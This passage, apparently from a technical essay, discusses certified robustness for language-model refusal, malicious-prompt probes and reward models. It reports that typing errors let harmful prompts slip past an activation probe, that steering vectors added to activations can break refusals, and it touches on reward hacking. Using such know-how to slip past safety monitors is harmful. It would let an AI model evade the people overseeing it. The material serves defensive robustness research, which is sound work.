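Either way, the guarantee covers the probe's classification, not the model's behaviour. David and colleagues found that typing errors can change the first without changing the second. They trained a probe to detect malicious prompts from the activation at the last token of the user's message, then added an average of 3.3 typing errors per message. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, detection fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, although the model usually responded as before. They recovered most of the loss by appending about 30 fixed tokens to the message and reading the activation at the end of those. A typo's effect fades with distance, so the activation shifts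 less there. This may be an easier way to make a probe robust than enlarging its certified radius.

### A radius for reward models

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) does a related calculation for reward models, which score a chat model's replies during training. Training makes a reply more likely if its score is above the average for a group of replies to the same prompt, and less likely if it is below. The paper calculates how much the reward model would have to change before a reply's score moved to the other side of that average.

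The score is w·h plus a constant, where h is the reply's final hidden state and w a vector of learned weights. Let A be the reply's score minus the group average. In their main version the disturbance is to w, and the radius is

|A| ÷ ‖h − h̄‖,

where h̄ is the group's average hidden state. An appendix gives the version for hidden states, |A| ÷ ‖w‖. Because the system is linear, smoothing gives the same answer as measuring the distance directly, apart from a factor for the group's size.

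The hidden-state radius adds little to |A|, because ‖w‖ is the same for every reply and both measures therefore rank replies in the same order. The radius also holds only if one reply's hidden state moves, or if the total movement is limited. If all K hidden states in a group can move by the same length at once, the reply can change sides when each moves |A| ÷ (2‖w‖(1 − 1/K)), which is a little over half the radius for a group of eight.

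Ono and colleagues tested the version of the radius for disturbed weights. They added noise to all of the reward model's parameters in one test and to its input embeddings in another, and recorded how often each reply stayed on the same side of the average. The rank correlation between this frequency and the radius was 0.72 in the first test and 0.67 in the second. It is encouraging that the formula predicts the effect of noise passing through the whole network fairly well, since it uses only the last layer.

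A researcher could run the same check for refusal by measuring each harmful request's distance to a linear probe's boundary and comparing it with how often the model still refuses that request when random vectors are added to its activations. If the directions that break refusal mostly differ from request to request, as the transfer results suggest, the correlation should be weak.

### Guarantees against random disturbances only

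A weaker guarantee than a certified radius may be enough when no attacker is choosing the shift. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* uses certificates that bound how often random changes to a prompt, such as typos and altered formatting, change a model's answer.

For classification tasks in which the first token is the answer, the method measures how far the correct answer's score is ahead, then uses the average and variance of that lead under random changes to bound the failure rate. One of its two bounds is Chebyshev's inequality, which is conservative because it holds for any distribution. For a failure rate of at most 10%, its usual form requires an average lead of 3.2 standard deviations, compared with 1.3 for a normal distribution.

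Because the method is cautious, it certified only 8–9% of examples against formatting changes and 9–32% against changes to the text in three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. A correction that subtracts the predicted average effect of the disturbance raised these ranges to 17–56% for formatting and 14–64% for text. The models correctly answered nearly all disturbed versions of the certified examples.

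The activation example already contains a guarantee of this kind. The lower bound of 0.930 means that, with 99.9% confidence, at most 7.0% of random vectors at that dose break the refusal. This guarantee applies to the original model without any vote, and it doesn't require multiplying by σ or assuming anything about the boundary. It covers only random vectors, so a deliberately chosen vector could still break the refusal.

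### Noise with a shape

Isotropic noise treats every direction alike, but activations vary far more along some directions than others. A certificate can take account of this if the noise has a covariance matrix Σ modelled on the activations' own. Rescaling the space so that the noise becomes isotropic, applying the theorem there and scaling back gives a guarantee for every shift δ with

√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) < Φ⁻¹(p).

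The certified region is now an ellipsoid whose radius along each axis is Φ⁻¹(p) times the noise's standard deviation along that axis. If the standard deviation along some axis were 12% of the activation's length and p were still 0.930, the guarantee along that axis would reach 18% of that length. That would cover the shift caused by changing a question mark, if the whole shift lay along that axis. Typos plausibly move activations along directions in which activations already vary a lot, but nobody seems to have used this to build a certificate.

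Shaping doesn't move the refusal boundary farther away. If the boundary is flat, the ellipsoid touches it just as the ball did and is longer only in harmless directions. Ono and colleagues describe a similar change for reward models, with an ellipsoid based on how firmly the training data determine each weight. They kept the ball because the ellipsoid requires access to those data.

A more extreme choice is to confine the noise to a few directions known to control refusal. In five dimensions, noise with σ = 1.17% is only 2.6% of the activation's length, compared with 75% in all 4,096, so the voting system's answers would hardly suffer. The certificate then covers only shifts that lie entirely within those five dimensions, because no noise is added in any other direction. It could guarantee that refusal survives a small push along the refusal direction, but it would exclude practically every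 random vector, including the ones that broke refusals in the first place.

### Carrying the radius back to the input

Attackers usually control a model's input, so a certified radius R at a hidden layer is more useful if it also implies a radius for the input. It implies one if the layers below stretch distances by at most a factor of L. Any input change shorter than R/L then shifts the hidden activations by less than R, which the certificate covers.

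*Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (Zeng, Su and Huang, 2021) applies this to image classifiers. It builds the lower part of each network from layers designed to have L = 1, so the two radii are equal. The method aims to make smoothing faster, since each noisy copy has to pass through only the upper part.

On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, certifying an image took 7.9 seconds instead of 11.2. The average certified radius fell from 0.472 to 0.444 and accuracy from 80.8% to 77.6%. Adding the noise at a higher layer saved more time but reduced accuracy more, because more of the network had to be built from the restricted layers. On ImageNet the time fell by about half. The paper's ordinary smoothed network was 69% accurate at σ = 1, where Cohen and colleagues reported 44%, so the settings must differ and the ImageNet radii aren't comparable with the earlier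 ones.

A chat model doesn't have such lower layers, and retraining one with L = 1 would probably make it much less capable, judging by how the restriction hurt small image networks. Standard attention has no finite L that holds for all inputs. One could estimate L near a particular prompt, but the estimate would not be a proof.

A more basic problem with text is that the smallest change to a prompt replaces, adds or removes a whole token, whereas an attacker can change a pixel slightly. The mildest edit that David and colleagues measured moved the activation by more than three times R, and the activation at the edited token itself by over 40 times R. A radius of 1.7% would therefore most likely certify no edits to the prompt. A guarantee about prompts has to be defined directly by the number of edits, as Cheng and colleagues try to do.

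### Who could cause a shift smaller than R

Someone who can only type can't make use of the certified region, because every message other than the one the operator certified produces activations well outside it.

An attacker who can write to the activations, such as somebody who has downloaded the model, can also switch off the noise and the vote, so the certificate offers no protection against them. A developer who adds a steering vector for an honest purpose would keep the vote running and could benefit from the certificate. Testing a new vector on some requests reveals little about others, whereas a certified request is safe from every vector shorter than R. The developer would still need a certificate for each request of interest, and a vector of 1.7% is far weaker than the vectors of 25% and up used in steering experiments.

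Small numerical errors are closer to the size that a certified radius can cover. Rounding an activation once to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changes each coordinate by at most 0.4%, so the whole shift at a token is under a quarter of R. But these errors differ between tokens, so they require the version with independent noise, which allows a much smaller shift per token. No adversary chooses these errors or the noise from analogue chips, so for both, a bound on the original model's failure rate is easier to get and probably more useful than a certified radius.

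A worst-case guarantee would matter most if a model's lower layers ran on a machine that the model's operator didn't trust, because that machine could send any activation to the upper layers. The operator would need some way to limit how far the activations had moved, such as recomputing a random sample and rejecting any that were off by more than 1.7%. But sampling would catch only some of the altered activations, and an operator who could recompute all of them wouldn't need the certificate.
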